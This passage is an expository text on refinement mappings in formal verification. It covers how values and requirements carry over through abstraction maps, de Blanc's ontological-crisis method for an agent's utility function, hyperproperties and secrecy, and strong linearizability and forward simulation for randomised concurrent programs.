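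We can still say that the value is between 2 and 10. To give a single number, we would need a probability that neither system specifies. If customers take tea with probability q, the average is 10q + 2(1 − q) = 2 + 8q, which is 6 when q = 1/2. But an average may not answer the original question. If the requirement was that every state after a coin be worth at least 5, an average of 6 passes even though half the sales correspond to a state of A that fails.

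A translated requirement can also be true of the prediction but false of the actual machine. For example, "The machine has already chosen the drink" holds in both of A's states after the coin is inserted, so it also holds in the extended system. It is false of the actual machine, C, which is still waiting for the customer to choose.

### What the old value leaves out

If f maps two detailed states to the same abstract state, they get the same value. For example, dropping the minutes maps the 720 states of an hour-minute clock to 12 hours. If v assigns 5 to three o'clock, then 3:00 and 3:59 both get 5. Someone with a train to catch at 3:30 would value those times differently, but v can't distinguish them because it was defined for a clock without minutes.

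Details missing from A get no value of their own. If A's states record only which drink the machine will serve, hot tea and cold tea are both worth 10. The mapping is the same whether the people who wrote v considered temperature and didn't care or never thought about it, so the equal values don't show that temperature is unimportant. But a designer guided only by v(f(s)) would have no reason to pay for a heater.

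The mapping also determines when C receives a value. In Lamport's digit-by-digit addition, the abstract variable *end* becomes true after C adds the first pair of digits. If A's finished state has a value of 1, C receives the full 1 while most of the addition remains to be done.

Different correct proofs can give v different values. If v is the payer's abstract balance in Mondex, then while 3 is in transit from a card that held 10, the same state of the real cards gives v = 7 under the backward simulation and v = 10 under the later forward one. Condition R1 fixes only the external part of f(s), so every refinement mapping gives the same value if v depends only on the external state, but the values can differ if v depends on A's internal state.

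### A shared reading of the external state

R1 makes sense only if both systems describe external states in the same terms. Abadi and Lamport give the example of a register whose initial value is the integer −3 in A and the string of bits 1111100 in C. We can't say whether C implements A until we know how to read the bits as an integer, and the usual conventions disagree:

| Convention | Value of 1111100 |
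|---|---|
| Ordinary binary, with no negative numbers | 124 |
| The first bit is a minus sign and the rest is the size | −60 |
| Two's complement: the first bit counts as −64 | −4 |
| Ones' complement: inverting every bit changes the sign | −3 |

Only the last convention agrees with A. Abadi and Lamport assume that someone has already chosen a reading and used it to translate C into A's terms. The reading is therefore a premise of the proof, and checking R1 to R4 cannot show that the register's users share it. If they use two's complement, the register starts at −4, and a requirement that it never fall below −3 fails immediately.

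A refinement mapping also requires C to implement A, so it does not help when the old model turns out to be wrong. De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, considers an artificial agent whose goal is a utility function U, which assigns a number to each state in its model of the world. When the agent adopts a new model, de Blanc looks for a map φ from new states to old ones and evaluates the new states with U ∘ φ, which has the same form as v(f(s)). But φ is approximate, and it sends each new state to a probability distribution over old ones. A computer searches for φ and a map in the other direction so that, using both maps, each model predicts the other's transitions and observations as closely as possible. In de Blanc's example, an agent wants to stand at the right end of a corridor that it believes has four squares, then learns that there are five.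 No exact mapping exists, because three steps from the left end lead to the right end in the old model but not in the new one. The best map found in ten searches sends the new middle square to each of the two old middle squares with probability of about 1/2, and every other square to its obvious counterpart. The right end keeps its utility of 1, and the other squares get 0. If the old middle squares had utilities of 10 and 2, the new one would get about 6. This is an average over possible translations of the present state, while the 6 in the drinks machine example was an average over what the customer might do next. De Blanc describes the method as ad hoc and says that it would take too much computation for large models.

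### Probabilities and secrets

Some requirements concern all of a system's behaviours together, such as "the machine serves tea half the time" or "an observer cannot work out the password". In *Verifying Hyperproperties with TLA*, Lamport and Schneider (2021) distinguish a property, which is true or false of a single behaviour, from a hyperproperty, which is true or false of a set of behaviours. When C refines A, any visible property that holds for every visible behaviour of A also holds for every visible behaviour of C. A hyperproperty of A may not hold for C, because C may lack some of A's visible behaviours, and a hyperproperty can be true of a set but false of a subset.

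A system's set of behaviours doesn't specify how likely each one is. If A may serve either drink, a machine that always serves tea implements A, even if A's designers expected an even split. Lamport and Schneider note that such requirements need a probability measure on the system.

*The Shadow Knows* (Morgan, 2006) gives an example about secrecy with a hidden variable h and a visible variable v. Suppose both range from 0 to 3. A sets v to any number in this range, and C sets v to h. Every outcome of C is a possible outcome of A, so C refines A. An observer who knows the program learns nothing about h from A but learns its exact value from C. Secrecy requires that, whatever the observer sees, other values of h could have led to the same observation. C fails this requirement because it lacks the behaviours of A in which other values of h lead to the same v.

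Morgan fixes this by adding a third variable, the shadow, which holds all the values h could have, given what the observer has seen. After A's step the shadow is still {0, 1, 2, 3}, but after C's step it contains only h. Under Morgan's stricter form of refinement, C does not refine A, because it reduces the observer's ignorance of h. Setting v to 0 afterwards would not change this, because the observer has already seen the earlier value.

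### Programs that toss coins

Probabilities can change even when the randomness comes from coin tosses in a program and not from the objects it uses. *Linearizable Implementations Do Not Suffice for Randomized Distributed Computation* (Golab, Higham and Woelfel, 2011) compares atomic objects, whose operations are instantaneous, with linearizable implementations, whose operations only appear instantaneous in each run. An adversary decides which process takes the next step and tries to cause a bad result.

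In one example, a register starts at 1. A writer stores 2, tosses a coin to choose between 0 and 2, and stores the result. A reader reads the register once, and the adversary tries to make the reader get a low number. With an atomic register, the lowest average the adversary can achieve is 1, because a read before both writes gives 1, a read between them gives 2, and a read after both gives 0 or 2 with equal probability.

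The implementation uses three bits, numbered 0 to 2, and the register's value is the position of the lowest bit that equals 1. To store a number, the writer sets the bit at the position equal to that number to 1 and then clears all lower bits. The reader goes up from bit 0 until it finds a 1, then rechecks the lower bits on the way back down, and returns the lowest position where it found a 1.

The adversary lets the reader go up as far as bit 1, which is 1 at the start. It then lets the writer finish before the reader goes back down:

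| Coin | Bits 0, 1, 2 after the writer finishes | Number read | When an atomic read would give this number |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1, 0, 1 | 0 | After both writes |
| 2 | 0, 0, 1 | 1 | Before both writes |

The average is now 1/2. Each run is correct by itself, but the equivalent atomic read comes after the coin toss in one run and before it in the other. With an atomic register, the adversary would have to foresee the toss to achieve this, but here it uses the same schedule in both cases and doesn't need to see the coin.

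Golab and colleagues propose a stricter condition, *strong linearizability*, which requires a way to order the operations so that, as a run continues, the order changes only by adding new operations at the end. They prove that, under this condition, an adversary who sees every coin toss immediately has the same power as with atomic objects. Herlihy and Wing's queue does not meet this condition, because the order of two overlapping enqueues may have to change when a later dequeue takes an item.

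### Why forward simulation preserves more

*Putting Strong Linearizability in Context* (Attiya and Enea, 2019) extends this idea to abstract objects that need not be atomic. A scheduler chooses the object's steps and can base each choice on everything that has happened so far. C *strongly observationally refines* A if, for every program and every scheduler for that program with C, some scheduler for the program with A produces exactly the same set of observable runs. Ordinary refinement allows a different scheduler for each run. Because the two sets of runs are equal, any hyperproperty that holds for the program with A under every scheduler also holds with C.

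A forward simulation provides the scheduler for A, since it matches each step of C using only what has happened so far. A backward simulation may depend on the result of a future coin toss.

*Hyperproperty-Preserving Register Specifications (Extended Version)* (Ben Shimon, Lahav and Shoham, 2024) gives a simple case in which the difference matters. To read a register, a process loads the stored number twice and may return either result. A second process writes 1, writes 2 and then tosses a coin that gives 1 or 2. With an atomic register, the number read equals the result of the toss with probability 1/2. With the double load, the adversary can make the reader load 1 and then 2, wait for the toss, and return whichever number matches the result.

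There is no forward simulation from C to the atomic register A because, as with the drinks machine, A fixes the result before C does. After the second load, the atomic read has either already taken the 1 or can return only 2, while C can still return either value.

Secrets can leak for the same reason. In Attiya and Enea's example, one process pushes 0 onto a stack and another then pushes 1. Each of them starts to remove an item, but the scheduler pauses both right after they read the position of the top of the stack. A third process then pushes 2 and reads a secret bit. In the stack implementation they consider, the 2 no longer affects the two paused removals, so whichever process continues first gets 1 and the other gets 0. The scheduler can therefore always make the number removed by the process that pushed 0 equal the secret bit, which no scheduler can do with an atomic stack.

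Morgan's example is consistent with this result, even though it has a forward simulation because A can always choose the same v as C. Attiya and Enea require the program to keep its secret with A under every scheduler, and A is insecure by that standard because a scheduler can look at h and set v to its value.

### The correction for infinite runs

Attiya and Enea stated that C strongly observationally refines A exactly when there is a forward simulation from C to A. This holds for finite runs but not for infinite ones. *On Strong Observational Refinement and Forward Simulation* (Derrick, Doherty and colleagues, 2021) gives a counterexample in which two processes each add a number to a shared counter. A process reads the counter and stores the new total only if the other process has not interfered, and otherwise tries again. In the paper's implementation, even a read by the other process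 counts as interference, so a scheduler can make both processes retry forever by alternating them, whereas atomic additions would always finish. A forward simulation still exists, because A can match each failed attempt by doing nothing.

Derrick and colleagues repair the result with a well-founded measure, much like the one CompCert uses to exclude silent loops. The measure must decrease whenever C takes a step and A does nothing. They prove that a forward simulation with such a measure guarantees strong observational refinement.

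*Weak Progressive Forward Simulation is Necessary and Sufficient for Strong Observational Refinement* (Dongol, Schellhorn and Wehrheim, 2022) shows that this requirement is stricter than necessary. In its counterexample, both systems can delay a reply forever. C can give either of two replies at any time, but A loses one of them as soon as it takes an internal step. To keep both replies available, A has to do nothing for as long as C delays, and a measure cannot decrease forever. But if C delays forever, A can take internal steps forever too. Dongol and colleagues therefore require the measure to decrease only if A cannot take internal steps forever from its current state. With this change, such a simulation exists exactly when C strongly observationally refines A.

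### When no forward simulation to an atomic object exists

Many useful implementations have no forward simulation to an atomic object, so one may have to compare them with a more complicated A. Attiya and Enea point out that Herlihy and Wing's queue has a forward simulation to a queue that keeps its items only partially ordered. One can therefore learn how a randomised program behaves with Herlihy and Wing's queue by analysing it with the partially ordered queue, although for infinite runs the simulation must also meet the condition on progress.

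Changing the implementation can also limit the adversary's advantage. *Blunting an Adversary Against Randomized Concurrent Programs with Linearizable Implementations* (Attiya, Enea and Welch, 2021) studies a program that terminates with probability at least 1/2 if its registers are atomic. With a well-known implementation in which processes exchange messages, an adversary can schedule the program's coin toss while an operation is still requesting the latest value from other processes, and so ensure that the program never terminates. If each operation requests the value twice and chooses one of the two results at random, the program terminates with probability at least 1/8. As the number of repetitions grows, the probability of a bad result approaches its value with atomic registers.
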